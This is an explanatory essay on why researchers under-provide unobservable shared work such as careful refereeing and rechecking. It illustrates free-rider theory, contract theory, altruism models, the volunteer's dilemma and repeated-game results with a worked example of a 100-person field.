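# Sustaining cooperation in research communities when contributions to shared goals cannot be observed

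## What is an unobservable contribution to a shared goal?

An unobservable contribution is work for a shared goal that others cannot attribute to the person who did it, or whose quality they cannot judge. Research communities depend on a lot of this work. A referee spends a weekend checking a proof line by line, when a quick read would have produced a similar report. A biologist reruns an analysis that already gave the answer she wanted. A chemist leaves a dangerous detail out of a paper, and readers never learn that it was omitted. Everyone in the field benefits a little from such work, but the person who does it bears nearly all of the burden.

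Economists, game theorists, psychologists and philosophers have studied why people do or don't do this kind of work, mostly with examples from outside science. In *The Free Rider Problem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025), the philosopher Garrett Cullity finds a clear statement of the basic difficulty in David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739–40. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people cannot, because each will look for a pretext to "lay the whole burden on others". In the larger group, each person's share matters less and it is harder to know what the others are doing. In research, it can be hard to know what others are doing even in a small group. A subfield's forty members may all know each other by first name and still be unable to say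 which of the others read manuscripts carefully.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good benefits every member of a group, whether or not that member helped to produce it. Economists usually use a stricter definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces to Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave in the 1950s. One person's use of the good must leave no less of it for others, and it must be impossible to exclude anyone from using it. A streetlight meets both conditions. So does a scientific idea once it is public, unless a patent restricts its use. The general trustworthiness of a field's results also meets both conditions, and it cannot be patented.

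Free riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. Cullity gives three conditions under which people have a reason to do so, and they fit refereeing closely. First, the benefit each member receives depends mainly on what others contribute, since other people's reviews determine whether the papers she relies on are sound. Second, a member probably loses more by contributing than she gains. Third, one member's decision has little effect on how much the others contribute. A referee in this position can reason that if colleagues review carefully, she will have a reliable literature anyway, and if they don't, her own care will not give her one, so she does better to skim either way. If everybody reasons like this, nobody produces the good. This is still a free rider problem, although strictly speaking nobody is free riding, because there is no good to enjoy.

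Righi and Takács (2016), in *The Miracle of Peer Review and Development in Science*, apply this reasoning to journals. They conclude that self-interest gives a referee no reason to write a thorough or impartial review, so authors run no risk when they submit poor work. They also observe that reviewers and authors put in a lot of effort, and their "miracle" is the gap between this effort and what self-interest would produce.

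Some contributions use up a person's own resources, such as the day a referee gives to a manuscript or the week a scientist gives to rechecking her own result. Others consist of holding back, as when a factory limits its pollution or a chemist withholds a hazardous detail. In 1916 the economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote that if everyone but one person holds back, the community loses very little and that person gains more than his share of the loss. This fits pollution better than dangerous knowledge, because a single published recipe may do most of the harm that a hundred would. If so, one person's restraint matters a great deal, but only while everyone else who knows the recipe also keeps quiet.

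### A field of 100 researchers

The Encyclopedia's entry on public goods gives the example of Bob and Sally, who would each value a radio station at 100. The station costs 150. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Whatever Sally does, Bob is better off keeping his money. The same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station isn't built.

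Suppose a field has 100 researchers, each of whom can spend one day a month on shared work such as careful refereeing, rechecking or documentation. A researcher who does this gives up 1 unit of career value, because she could have spent the day on a paper of her own. Her work gives 0.05 units of benefit to each of the 100 researchers, including herself. The total benefit is therefore 5 units, far more than the 1 unit she gives up.

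If *k* of the other researchers contribute, a researcher receives 0.05 × (*k* + 1) − 1 when she also contributes and 0.05 × *k* when she does not, so contributing leaves her 0.95 worse off.

| Number of others who contribute | Her payoff if she contributes | Her payoff if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.95 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.55 | 2.50 |
| 99 | 4.00 | 4.95 |

If all 100 contribute, each gains 4. A lone contributor loses 0.95, and a lone free rider among 99 contributors gains 4.95. Whatever the others do, each person does better by 0.95 if she keeps the day for herself, yet everyone is better off when all contribute than when nobody does. Game theorists call this a many-person Prisoner's Dilemma.

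The harm that a free rider causes is easy to overlook. When she doesn't contribute her day, the other 99 researchers lose 4.95 in total, but each loses only 0.05, and she takes nothing away from anyone by reading the literature that they keep in order. Cullity suggests that people may free ride more readily when they think it is harmless.

The example assumes that the hundredth day of checking is worth as much as the first and that everyone gives up the same amount to do it, but real fields are less regular. Cullity points out that in some free rider problems, not contributing isn't always the better choice for the individual. A citizen with no police force might gain by joining a local patrol, though the same citizen would gladly dodge the tax for a force that already existed. Likewise, a researcher in a field where nobody checked anything might benefit from checking the few results that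 she builds on. The example is still useful because it isolates the researcher's net loss from giving the day, which is 0.95. A reward of more than that for giving the day, or an equally large penalty for keeping it, would tip the decision. This is roughly the remedy that the economist Mancur Olson proposed in 1965, but it requires somebody to know who gave the day.

### Four ways for work to escape notice

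Contract theory, the study of how to reward people whose actions one cannot fully see, is the branch of economics that deals most directly with this difficulty. Its main results appear in *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's prize in economics. In the standard setting, a "principal", such as a company's owner, hires an "agent", such as its manager. A research field has no owner, and the nearest equivalents are the editors, funders and hiring committees who hand out rewards. A contribution may be unobservable to them in at least four ways.

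*The individual act is hidden, but the total is visible.* Suppose that twelve laboratories pool their data and the combined file turns out to be clean. Somebody clearly checked it, but nobody can say who. Holmström analysed this situation in 1982 as "moral hazard in teams". He showed that when team members simply share out what they jointly produce, the result is always inefficient, because a member who slackens saves all of her own effort but loses only part of what it would have produced. In the field of 100, if 60 people each give a day, every free rider receives 3.00. Anyone able to measure that could work out that 60 people had contributed, but not which ones. If one of the 60 stopped, the figure would drop only to 2.95, a change that ordinary noise would easily hide.

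*Others can sometimes see that a contribution was made but not how good it was.* An editor knows who returned a report and when, but may not know whether the referee followed the derivation in the appendix. A reward can do harm here because it depends on what the editor can count. In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an agent who divides effort between two tasks, one easy to measure and one hard. Strong pay for the measurable task draws effort away from the other, so it may be best to offer only weak incentives for both. The Academy cites field experiments that support this. When Chinese factories introduced a bonus for each piece produced, output rose and quality fell. Teachers whose pay depended on test scores spent more time preparing pupils for the test, but there was little sign that they otherwise taught more or better. Journals differ from factories and schools, but a journal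 that paid referees per report would have reason to worry about the quality of the reports.

*Colleagues know about the contribution but cannot prove it to those who hand out rewards.* A postdoc's colleagues may all know that she catches their mistakes before publication. Contract theorists distinguish what the parties can observe from what a court could verify, because a contract cannot usefully promise payment for something that no court can establish. A hiring committee is in a similar position to the court. A colleague can describe the postdoc's help in a letter, but the committee cannot tell that letter from one written out of friendship. The postdoc is still better placed than an anonymous referee, because the people she helped can thank her and return the favour.

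*Even the total is unknown for years.* Much useful work prevents problems, and it succeeds when they don't happen. Repenning and Sterman (2001) spent a decade studying what happens to maintenance, training and process improvement when companies are under pressure, and conducted more than a dozen in-depth case studies. The title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, comes from an engineer at a car company. They found that people who skip such work usually have a grace period, because output rises at once while the underlying capability declines slowly. Improvement work on the machines in a workshop takes months to show results. For something as complicated as product development, it can take several years.

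In one of their cases, which comes close to research, a firm wanted its engineers to build a shared library of reusable designs. An engineer who did not stop to document her work finished her own project sooner, but everyone who might have used what she had learned lost out later. Managers in such firms also tend to misjudge their workers. In Repenning and Sterman's illustration, pressure from above yields six extra hours of output per worker each week, two from harder work and four from skipping improvement work. The manager sees only the total and concludes that the workers had been lazy. The parallel with a scientific field is loose because these companies have bosses and quotas, but the delay works the same way in both. If the benefits in the field of 100 arrived only after ten years, nobody today could tell whether everyone gives the day or nobody does.

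A single piece of work can escape notice in more than one of these ways. Researchers recheck their own published results in private, and a failure to recheck may not show for years. In a post for the London School of Economics (LSE, 2021), researchers described inviting colleagues to declare publicly that they had lost confidence in one of their own findings. They received few statements, and then ran an anonymous survey across fields. Almost half of the respondents had lost confidence in a finding they had published, and about half of those attributed this to their own mistake or poor judgement. The overwhelming majority said that no public record of their doubts existed. The researchers stress that the sample was not representative, so the figures do not show how common this is in science at large. They do suggest that readers of the literature cannot distinguish authors who rechecked and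 found nothing wrong from authors who found a problem and said nothing.

### Unobserved and unrewarded

Contributions that nobody sees often go unrewarded too, but either problem can occur without the other.

Some work can be easily observed but is barely rewarded. The Psychological Science Accelerator (PSA) is a network of laboratories that runs very large joint studies, which need people to coordinate sites, build surveys and keep track of hundreds of collaborators. *Recognizing Invisible Labor in the PSA* explains that these people get little credit because readers scan the list of authors and give most of it to the first and the last. The word "invisible" is a little misleading here, because the organisers knew who had done the work. They published profiles of five of these contributors, one of whom was the main point of contact for nearly 200 authors. But they had little to reward them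 with, and could offer only six stipends of 400 dollars.

Null results, meaning studies that fail to find the effect they looked for, are a less tidy example, because others can read the published ones but cannot see a researcher's decision to leave one unpublished. At the end of 2024 the publisher Springer Nature surveyed more than 11,000 researchers. *What 11,000 researchers said about null results* reports that 85 per cent of respondents thought it important to share such findings. Of those who had produced null results, 68 per cent had shared them in some form, but only 30 per cent had submitted them to a journal. Free riding might explain that gap, but so might an expectation that journals will reject null results. That expectation is only partly right, since *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, which draws on the same survey, gives an acceptance rate of 58 per cent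 for submitted manuscripts. Researchers presumably submit their stronger null results, so the rate for the unsubmitted ones might well be lower.

People can also be rewarded for work that nobody sees. In Holmström's model of career concerns, employers observe a person's results but not her effort or ability. Good results make high ability seem more likely and so lead to better offers later, which gives her a reason to work hard early on even at a fixed salary. This reason disappears in the last period of the model, when there are no later offers to gain. A scientist who privately tests her code five times may benefit in the same way, because her results hold up and other people come to trust them, even though no one knows about the tests. The mechanism requires the hidden effort to affect an outcome that bears her name. Careful anonymous refereeing improves somebody else's paper, so the mechanism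 gives referees little incentive to do it.

In the field of 100, whatever persuades a researcher to give the day has to be worth at least 0.95 to her. Concern for the goal might be enough, if she cares what her day does for the other 99. Reputation might be enough, if colleagues can at least suspect who does the work. Credit, the recognition for published work on which scientists' jobs, funding and standing depend, might reach some hidden work through its results. Finally, she may have an identity-based motive, which means that she values being a careful or responsible researcher, apart from what her care achieves and what anyone thinks of her. Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the wish for one's own good opinion, as well as other people's, among the ordinary incentives to cooperate. Other people can judge her only by what they can find out, but she knows at least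 roughly how carefully she read the manuscript.

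## Why would researchers who want the goal still not contribute?

In the field of 100, a researcher does better by keeping the day for herself, whatever the others do. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. Even if she wants a reliable literature very much, giving up her day makes it only slightly more reliable, and she gets nothing else in return.

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people usually won't act on a common interest unless their group is small or something besides the shared goal induces them to. He was challenging the assumption, held by many social scientists at the time, that people with a common interest would naturally act together to pursue it.

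### Olson's argument about groups

In what Olson called a privileged group, at least one member gains more from the good than she gives up by providing it alone. A laboratory that runs every experiment on one piece of software may maintain that software for everybody. If one of the 100 researchers gained 1.2 from a day of checking because her next paper rested on the results, she would do the checking, and the other 99 would benefit without contributing. This requires that one day of her work make a large enough difference to what she has at stake. A researcher who fears an AI catastrophe has her own life at stake, but a day of her work may hardly alter the risk.

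In an intermediate group, nobody gains enough to provide the good alone, but members notice whether each of the others contributes. They can bargain, or refuse to help someone who did not help them, so repeated dealings may sustain contributions. Olson thought such a group might or might not succeed. In a latent group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to any other member, so nobody reacts to it.

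Olson's definition of a latent group depends on whether members notice each other's contributions, although he had large groups in mind. A subfield of forty people may be an intermediate group when it organises a conference, since everyone can see who booked the rooms, but it is a latent group when it referees, because most members can't see how much work each referee does.

He also made a claim about size, which Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) quote in *Let Me, or Let George?*: "The larger a group is, the further it will fall short" of the best supply of the good. This is true of the field of 100 in one sense. If the field doubled to 200 and each day's work still gave 0.05 to everyone, the gain from full cooperation would rise from 4 to 9 per person, so a field where nobody contributed would forgo more. But each person would still lose 0.95 by contributing. That loss grows with group size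 only if people have to divide the benefit. A day's work worth 5 in total would give each of four people 1.25, which is more than the 1 given up by whoever did it, but it would give each of a hundred people only 0.05. Readers don't use up a literature, so in research the effect of size probably comes more from the difficulty of seeing who does what. The evidence on size is also mixed. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke point to empirical and theoretical work in which larger groups cooperate better.

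### Why selective incentives need a signal

Olson's remedy for latent groups was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a particular person contributed. He argued that trade unions and farm organisations kept their members through compulsion or through benefits, such as insurance, that outsiders could not get. A union can do this because it knows who has paid dues, but no one records which referees spent a fourth hour on the appendix. If a field gave a bonus of 1 to all 100 researchers, keeping the day would still be better by 0.95. If it gave the bonus to everyone who claimed to have done the checking, everyone would have a reason to claim it.

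An imperfect sign of who contributed can still be useful. In his economics prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes the "informativeness principle", which says that an additional signal helps in designing a reward if and only if it carries new information about what the person did. He gives the example of burglary insurance. A break-in is some evidence that the owner neglected the locks, so the owner should pay a fixed part of any loss. The value of what was stolen is no further evidence of neglect, so the insurer should cover the rest, however large it is. Similarly, an editor who finds an error in a published paper learns something about its referee, but she learns nothing more about the referee from how much damage the error did.

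Suppose a prize committee can identify careful researchers only roughly, and gives the prize to 60 per cent of those who gave the day and 50 per cent of those who didn't. Giving the day then raises a researcher's chance of the prize by 10 percentage points, so the prize has to be worth more than 9.5 to outweigh a loss of 0.95. If the rates were 51 and 50 per cent, the prize would have to be worth more than 95, and if they were equal, no prize would be large enough. In Holmström's model, a signal keeps some value however noisy it is, but people who dislike risk need compensation for facing a lottery, and here half of the researchers who kept their day would win anyway.

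### Holmström's theorem on teams

Even if nobody can tell who contributed, somebody may be able to measure what the whole field produced and reward everyone from that total. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) proves that when a team shares out everything it produces, no way of dividing the total removes the incentive to contribute too little.

In the field of 100, for example, the benefits are worth 500 if everyone contributes. Suppose, unrealistically, that they arrive as money that the field can divide however it likes. If one researcher keeps her day, output falls to 495. To deter her, the rule for dividing the money must reduce her payment by at least 1, which is what the day is worth to her. But nobody knows who kept the day, so the rule must reduce all 100 payments by at least 1. Total payments would then fall by at least 100, although the field has only 5 less to pay out.

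Five people could solve the problem in this example, because a day is all or nothing and produces five times what it costs. When people can adjust their effort finely, even two are too many. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes that fill gaps in Holmström's proof, gives the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Each of *n* members chooses how much effort to make, and effort is costly to her. The team sees only its total output, and the members' payments always add up to that output.
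2. At the efficient level of effort, a little more work from any member would cost her exactly as much as it added to output. A member who slackens slightly, so that output falls by a small amount *ε*, therefore saves herself about *ε*.
3. She will slacken unless her own payment falls by at least about *ε*.
4. Any other member could have caused the same fall in output. The rule must therefore cut every member's payment by about *ε*, or *nε* altogether.
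5. Output has fallen by only *ε*, so total payments can fall by only *ε*. With two or more members, this is less than the rule requires.

Suppose two co-authors split the proceeds of a paper equally. Each unit of effort adds 1 to the proceeds, and an effort of *a* costs its author *a*²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which leaves each author with 0.5 after her costs. But each receives only half of what her own effort adds, so she stops at an effort of 0.5 and ends up with 0.375. Changing the split does not solve the problem, because raising one author's incentive lowers the other's by the same amount. A bonus for reaching a target does not solve it either, as long as the authors always divide all the proceeds. Border gives two proofs of this result. The shorter one uses calculus, and Border labels it fake because it covers only rules under which payments change smoothly with output. The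 longer one also covers bonuses and sudden penalties.

The solution is to stop dividing all the output among the researchers. A funder could promise each of the 100 researchers 2 if output reaches 500 and nothing if it falls short. Anyone who kept her day for herself would then save 1 and lose 2. The funder would pay out 200 and keep the rest, but it would have to be willing to pay nothing if output were 495. Holmström saw this as a reason for firms to have owners separate from the workers, since an owner can withhold money that a partnership would be tempted to share out.

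A research field would have trouble copying this. Nobody can withhold a more reliable literature from its readers, so the funder would have to cut everyone's grants when the total fell short. One unlucky error would then cost 100 people grant money. The scheme also has a second stable outcome, in which nobody contributes. If a researcher expects even one colleague to keep the day for himself, the total will miss 500 whatever she does, so she may as well keep hers. And if the total takes ten years to emerge, the funder has nothing to measure in the meantime.

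The theorem has an exception when people dislike risk. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when output is low, can sometimes secure efficient effort while still paying everything out. A learned society seems unlikely to adopt such a contract. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) is more useful for research. It shows that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when only joint output is visible. Its method resembles a statistical test, in which one person's slacking noticeably affects the results of a laboratory of four but is hard to distinguish from chance in a field of 100.

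### How much would a researcher have to care?

So far the researcher has counted only her own gains and losses, and most scientists presumably care at least a little about their colleagues. Let *α* be the weight she puts on a benefit to each colleague, where 0 means indifference and 1 means that she values a colleague's gain as much as her own. Her day gives 0.05 to herself and 0.05 to each of 99 others, at a cost of 1. She does better by contributing if

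0.05 + *α* × 99 × 0.05 > 1,

that is, if *α* is greater than 0.95/4.95, or about 0.19. Banerjee (2025), in *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences*, builds a general model on the same comparison. A member of the group contributes up to the point where the private consumption she gives up is worth as much to her as the benefit to herself plus *α* times the benefit to everyone else.

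A weight of 0.19 means that she would give up 0.19 of her own career value to provide a colleague with 1. Some people feel that way about their close collaborators, but it is harder to feel it about 99 people, some of them rivals for the same jobs. The required weight falls as the field grows, because the same day of work helps more people. It is about 0.66 in a field of 30 and about 0.02 in a field of 1,000. Concern for others therefore counts against Olson's claim about size, provided that a researcher does not care less about each person as the number of strangers rises.

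On these figures, caring about the goal looks like a plausible answer, but that conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the hundredth day of checking is worth as much as the first.

### Why concern for results fades when others give

Suppose instead that the first day of checking each month is worth 0.05 to every researcher, and each further day is worth 0.0005 less than the one before, because the first checks catch the glaring errors and leave less to find. A researcher who cares about results now has to consider how many others are already checking.

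| Weight on each colleague's benefit | She gives the day only if fewer than this many others do |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 61 |
| 1 | 80 |

With constant returns, a weight of 0.2 was enough to make her always contribute. Now she stops once four colleagues are contributing. If everyone in the field had a weight of 0.5, 61 people would give the day and 39 would not, although the field as a whole would benefit from about 80 days. Banerjee finds a shortfall more generally. When every member contributes something, altruists who put less weight on others than on themselves always provide less of the good than a planner would choose. Her model can also produce too much of the good, but only when some members do not contribute. The rich may then overprovide it because they want to help the poor and cannot give them money directly.

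Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian worked out the general theory in 1986, for people who divide their income between private spending and gifts to a public good. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) review the model and its extensions in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. In the model, each person cares about the total supply of the public good, not about who provided it. She therefore chooses as if her income included everything the others give, except that she cannot spend their gifts on herself. When they give more, she acts as if she were richer. She wants a little more of both the public good and private spending, so she gives less.

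This leads to some odd results, and *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists several. If a government levies a fixed tax on people who already give and spends the proceeds on the same good, they cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax. Economists call such a fall in voluntary effort "crowding out". Moving income from one giver to another leaves the total supply unchanged, as long as both still give. Similarly, in the field where everyone has a weight of 0.5, if a funder hired professionals to do ten days of checking a month, ten of the 61 volunteers would stop, and the field would still get 61 days.

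*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that as a group grows, the proportion of people who contribute shrinks towards zero. When people differ only in income, only the richest continue to give, because everyone else is content with what the richest provide. In research, those still giving would be the people who cared most or had the most time to spare. If 61 members of the field have a weight of 0.5 and the other 39 have a weight of 0.3, those 39 contribute nothing, though each would have given the day if fewer than 35 others had.

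Andreoni took this as evidence against the model rather than as a forecast, since large charities have many small donors. He later named the American Red Cross and National Public Radio as organisations that the model could not describe. He concluded that people must have other motives for giving besides concern for the result. One candidate is warm glow, the satisfaction of giving itself. *Andreoni-Mcguire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving* makes the difference between the two motives precise. A person whose giving always depends partly on concern for the result stops giving once supply reaches some level. In a large economy, outside provision crowds out private giving completely if everyone has such a level, but not at all if even a modest fraction of people would never stop.

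These models assume that people know how much others contribute, but when contributions cannot be observed, they have to guess. A researcher with a weight of 0.5 who believes that 70 colleagues check carefully will not spend a day checking. If all 100 researchers believe this, nobody checks, and they have no evidence that they are wrong until errors come to light. Conversely, a researcher who cares about results and wrongly thinks that all her colleagues are careless has more reason to check, because she expects glaring errors to remain.

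### Unselfish people with different priorities

The 1 unit a researcher gives up by contributing need not be a personal benefit. She may skip the refereeing because she thinks her own project will do more good. Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, have debated a version of this problem.

Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. One values AI safety research one and a half times as much as work on climate change, and sees no value in local conservation. The other values conservation one and a half times as much as climate work, and sees no value in AI safety research. If each gives to her favourite cause, each considers the result as good as $1,500 spent on climate work. If both give to climate work, $2,000 is spent on it, which both consider better. Yet whatever the other does, each does more good by her own standards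 if she gives to her favourite, so the two face a Prisoner's Dilemma even though neither is selfish. On this view, the movement's advice to look for important causes that others neglect can amount to free riding on the people who fund causes with wider support.

Critics replied that the example depends on its numbers. If each donor thought her favourite cause ten times as valuable as climate work, separate giving would be worth 10,000 to her and joint giving only 2,000. With constant returns, joint giving is better by each donor's standards only if the number of donors exceeds the factor by which she prefers her own cause. The argument's proponent answered that when returns diminish, donors who disagree can nearly always find some improvement, though it may be small compared with the trouble of arranging it. Another critic asked who the other party was, since cooperation makes sense with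 someone who will notice it and respond, and a loose collection of people who care about the climate may do neither.

Everyone in a field values careful refereeing to some degree, but almost everyone values her own line of research more. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies long-run questions, shows how much can be lost in such cases. In its example, a million people each value a private project a thousand times as much as a shared one. If they all switch to the shared project, each is a thousand times better off by her own standards, but each would still prefer the others to switch without her. Forethought's writers at first hoped that voluntary contracts would solve this, but came to think that the free rider problem was surprisingly hard to escape. They are also doubtful about social norms, partly because social pressure may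 work only in communities of up to hundreds or thousands. Many research fields are small enough for that, but colleagues cannot press someone to contribute if they never see that she hasn't.

### When one more contribution decides the outcome

Some shared work is useless until enough people have done it. Suppose the field of 100 researchers wants to clean a common dataset, which takes 60 days of work. The finished dataset is worth 3 to each researcher, and an unfinished one is worth nothing. Keeping one's day is no longer a dominant strategy, because when exactly 59 others give theirs, a researcher who gives up a day worth 1 to her gets a dataset worth 3. With more or fewer than 59 others, her day doesn't affect whether the dataset gets finished.

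A selfish researcher should therefore contribute only if she thinks the chance of being the sixtieth is better than one in three. Concern for colleagues matters much more here than before, because the decisive day benefits everyone by 3. If she gives each colleague's benefit a weight of 0.19, a chance of about one in 60 is enough. But she has to estimate that chance without knowing precisely how altruistic the others are, a situation that *Private incentives in social dilemmas* (1988) treats as a game of incomplete information. For work of this kind, a public count of the days already given would help, even without names, because people could see when their own day was needed.

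At the other extreme, one contribution is enough. Suppose a researcher notices something odd in a dataset that everyone uses, and realises that 99 colleagues have probably noticed it too. Any one of them could settle the matter by checking. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation the volunteer's dilemma and observed that it has no dominant strategy (*Volunteer's Dilemma*, 1985). The researcher would rather leave the check to someone else, but if nobody else will do it, she would rather do it herself.

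Suppose a settled question is worth 1 to each of *n* people, and checking reduces the checker's payoff by 0.2. If they cannot agree on who should check, and all behave alike, each will check with some probability *p*. Someone who checks gets 0.8 for certain. Someone who waits gets 1 unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). People will choose at random only if checking and waiting have the same expected payoff, so (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) must equal 0.2. The chance that all *n* people wait is then 0.2^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

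| People who could check | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.20 |

Raising the number of people who could do the check from two to 100 makes it about five times as likely that nobody does it. Most of that increase occurs by the time there are ten people, and the risk never rises above 0.2, the ratio of cost to benefit. This failure is much milder than the one in the original field of 100, where nobody contributes at all. If the cost of the check were only 0.01, the chance that nobody in a field of 100 did it would be about 1 per cent.

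The volunteer's dilemma also has a remedy that does not require anyone to observe the work. If the field names one person to check, and everyone else therefore leaves it to her, she gets 0.8 by checking and nothing by not checking, so she has a reason to check even though nobody will know whether she did. This works only because she gains more from the check than she gives up to do it. It would not persuade her to do the day of general checking, for which she would give up 1 and gain 0.05.

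Bergstrom and colleagues looked for people who would rather do a job that needs only one person than leave it to somebody else. They put subjects in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one unlucky member a $10 bonus. Any of the others could volunteer to give up a small sum so that the unlucky person received nearly as much, and only the first volunteer had to pay. When helping cost $1 and was anonymous, the researchers classed 38 per cent of subjects as "last-resort" types, who would help if nobody else did but preferred someone else to do it. Another 21 per cent preferred not to help at all. About 22 per cent volunteered at the first possible moment, which makes sense only for someone who wants to be the one who helps. That share fell to 15 per cent when helping cost $4, and rose to 36 per cent when it cost $1 and the experimenters named those who paid.

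The stakes were a few dollars, so the percentages may not carry over to a week of unpaid work. The researchers' conclusion depends less on the exact figures. They argue that a minority of eager volunteers can overcome the free rider problem unless the good requires widespread participation. Fifteen such people in a field of 100 would be more than enough to get a suspicious dataset checked, but they could not referee all of the field's papers.

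## Can reputation and repeated dealings replace observation?

The calculations so far treated each decision in isolation, but researchers deal with one another for years. If a member of the field of 100 keeps her day for herself in March, her colleagues can respond in April. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same people face the same choice repeatedly and can react to what happened before.

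### The folk theorem

A researcher's discount factor, written *δ*, determines how much a later punishment matters to her. It is the value to her now of 1 unit of payoff in the next period. If *δ* is 0.95 and a period is a month, losing 1 unit next month is as bad as losing 0.95 today, and losing 1 unit every month forever, starting now, is as bad as losing 20 today. The discount factor also reflects the chance that the dealings will end. A postdoc who has a 5 per cent chance of leaving the field each month but is otherwise perfectly patient has a discount factor of about 0.95.

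Suppose all 100 researchers contribute as long as everyone else has, and stop for good once anyone keeps a day for herself. A researcher who keeps her day gets 4.95 this month instead of 4, and nothing afterwards. Contributing is better for her if 4/(1 − *δ*) exceeds 4.95, which only requires *δ* to be above about 0.19. Even entirely selfish researchers who care little about future months could therefore keep contributing indefinitely.

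The folk theorem generalises this example. If players are patient enough and know enough about each other's past behaviour, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. Universal free riding also remains stable, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from many experiments on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. They found that repetition affected cooperation, and that people were more likely to cooperate where cooperation can be stable in theory.

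In the simplest version of the folk theorem, everyone sees what everyone else did. Other versions allow noisy observation, but they usually fix the size of the group and then let the players become as patient as necessary. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) explains why this is misleading for large groups. Even patient players may not be patient enough relative to the size of the group, information is usually scattered among them, and at least a few may not behave rationally.

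### Strangers who punish for one another

Communities can sustain cooperation even when knowledge of members' conduct is scattered among them. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied communities whose members keep changing partners, so that a person who cheats may never meet the victim again. He showed that third parties can punish the cheat instead. A community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically.

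Cooperation can survive even without labels. Suppose strangers meet in pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and anyone who has been cheated starts cheating everybody she meets. One act of cheating then spreads through the community until it reaches the person who started it. Fear of this can keep everyone cooperating, even though nobody learns who cheated. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found that this threat works without players being extraordinarily patient and survives small amounts of noise.

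Contagion can deter careless anonymous refereeing only if the victim notices the carelessness. An author who receives a careless report could retaliate by writing careless reports herself, even without knowing who the referee was. But if the report is superficial and favourable, she will probably be pleased with it, and the readers it harms never see it.

### How much information a large field needs

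Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, ask how much a group must know about its members to sustain cooperation, given its size and their patience. Their model assumes independent noise, which means that each person's outcome depends on both their action and chance, and one person's luck is unrelated to another's. For example, a referee who means to be careful may still miss an error. The group learns about these outcomes only through a signal and cannot see anyone's intentions.

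Without noise, even a signal as crude as an alarm that sounds whenever anybody fails to contribute would support the all-or-nothing threat in a field of any size. But if each researcher who means to contribute has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given month, the alarm sounds in 63 per cent of months in a field of 100, even though everyone means well. In a field of 1,000, it sounds in more than 99.99 per cent of months, so one more person's contribution makes practically no difference to whether it sounds.

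Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how much a signal reveals by its channel capacity, *C*, a concept from information theory. This capacity, measured in bits, is the most that seeing the signal can reduce uncertainty about the individual outcomes. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In a field of 1,000 people, the alarm carries at most 1 bit a month, a count of how many people contributed carries at most about 10, and a full list of names carries up to 1,000.

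Their first theorem is that cooperation is impossible when (1 − *δ*)*N*/*C* is large, where *N* is the number of players. More exactly, the amount that the average player could gain in a single period by doing whatever suited her best is at most

*K* × *ū* × √( *δC* / ((1 − *δ*)*N*) ),

where *ū* is the range of possible payoffs and *K* depends only on the noise. When this limit is close to zero, hardly anyone is giving up anything for the sake of the future. The proof works by sharing out the information. What a person does can affect the signal only if the signal reveals something about her own outcome. Because the noise is independent, what the signal reveals about all the players separately cannot add up to more than *C*, which leaves *C*/*N* for the average player. An earlier result of theirs, from Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, then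 limits how strong an incentive the future can create from that much information.

For 1,000 researchers with a discount factor of 0.95, (1 − *δ*)*N* is 50. The theorem uses natural logarithms, so this corresponds to about 72 bits a month. A bare count of contributors provides far less than that, while a list of their names easily exceeds it. The figure is only an order of magnitude, because the theorem describes what happens as the ratio grows without limit. If people fail 10 per cent of the time, *K* is more than 11 and the formula squares it, so the minimum strictly proved for this field is over a hundred times lower. The way the requirement scales is more reliable than its level. Other things being equal, a field twice as large needs twice the information, and if *δ* rose to 0.995, the 72 bits would fall to about 7.

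Because the limit applies to the average player, a field can still give strong incentives to a few people whom everybody watches, such as the editor of its main journal. The limit holds no matter who receives the signal, even if only a trusted mediator sees it and advises each player privately.

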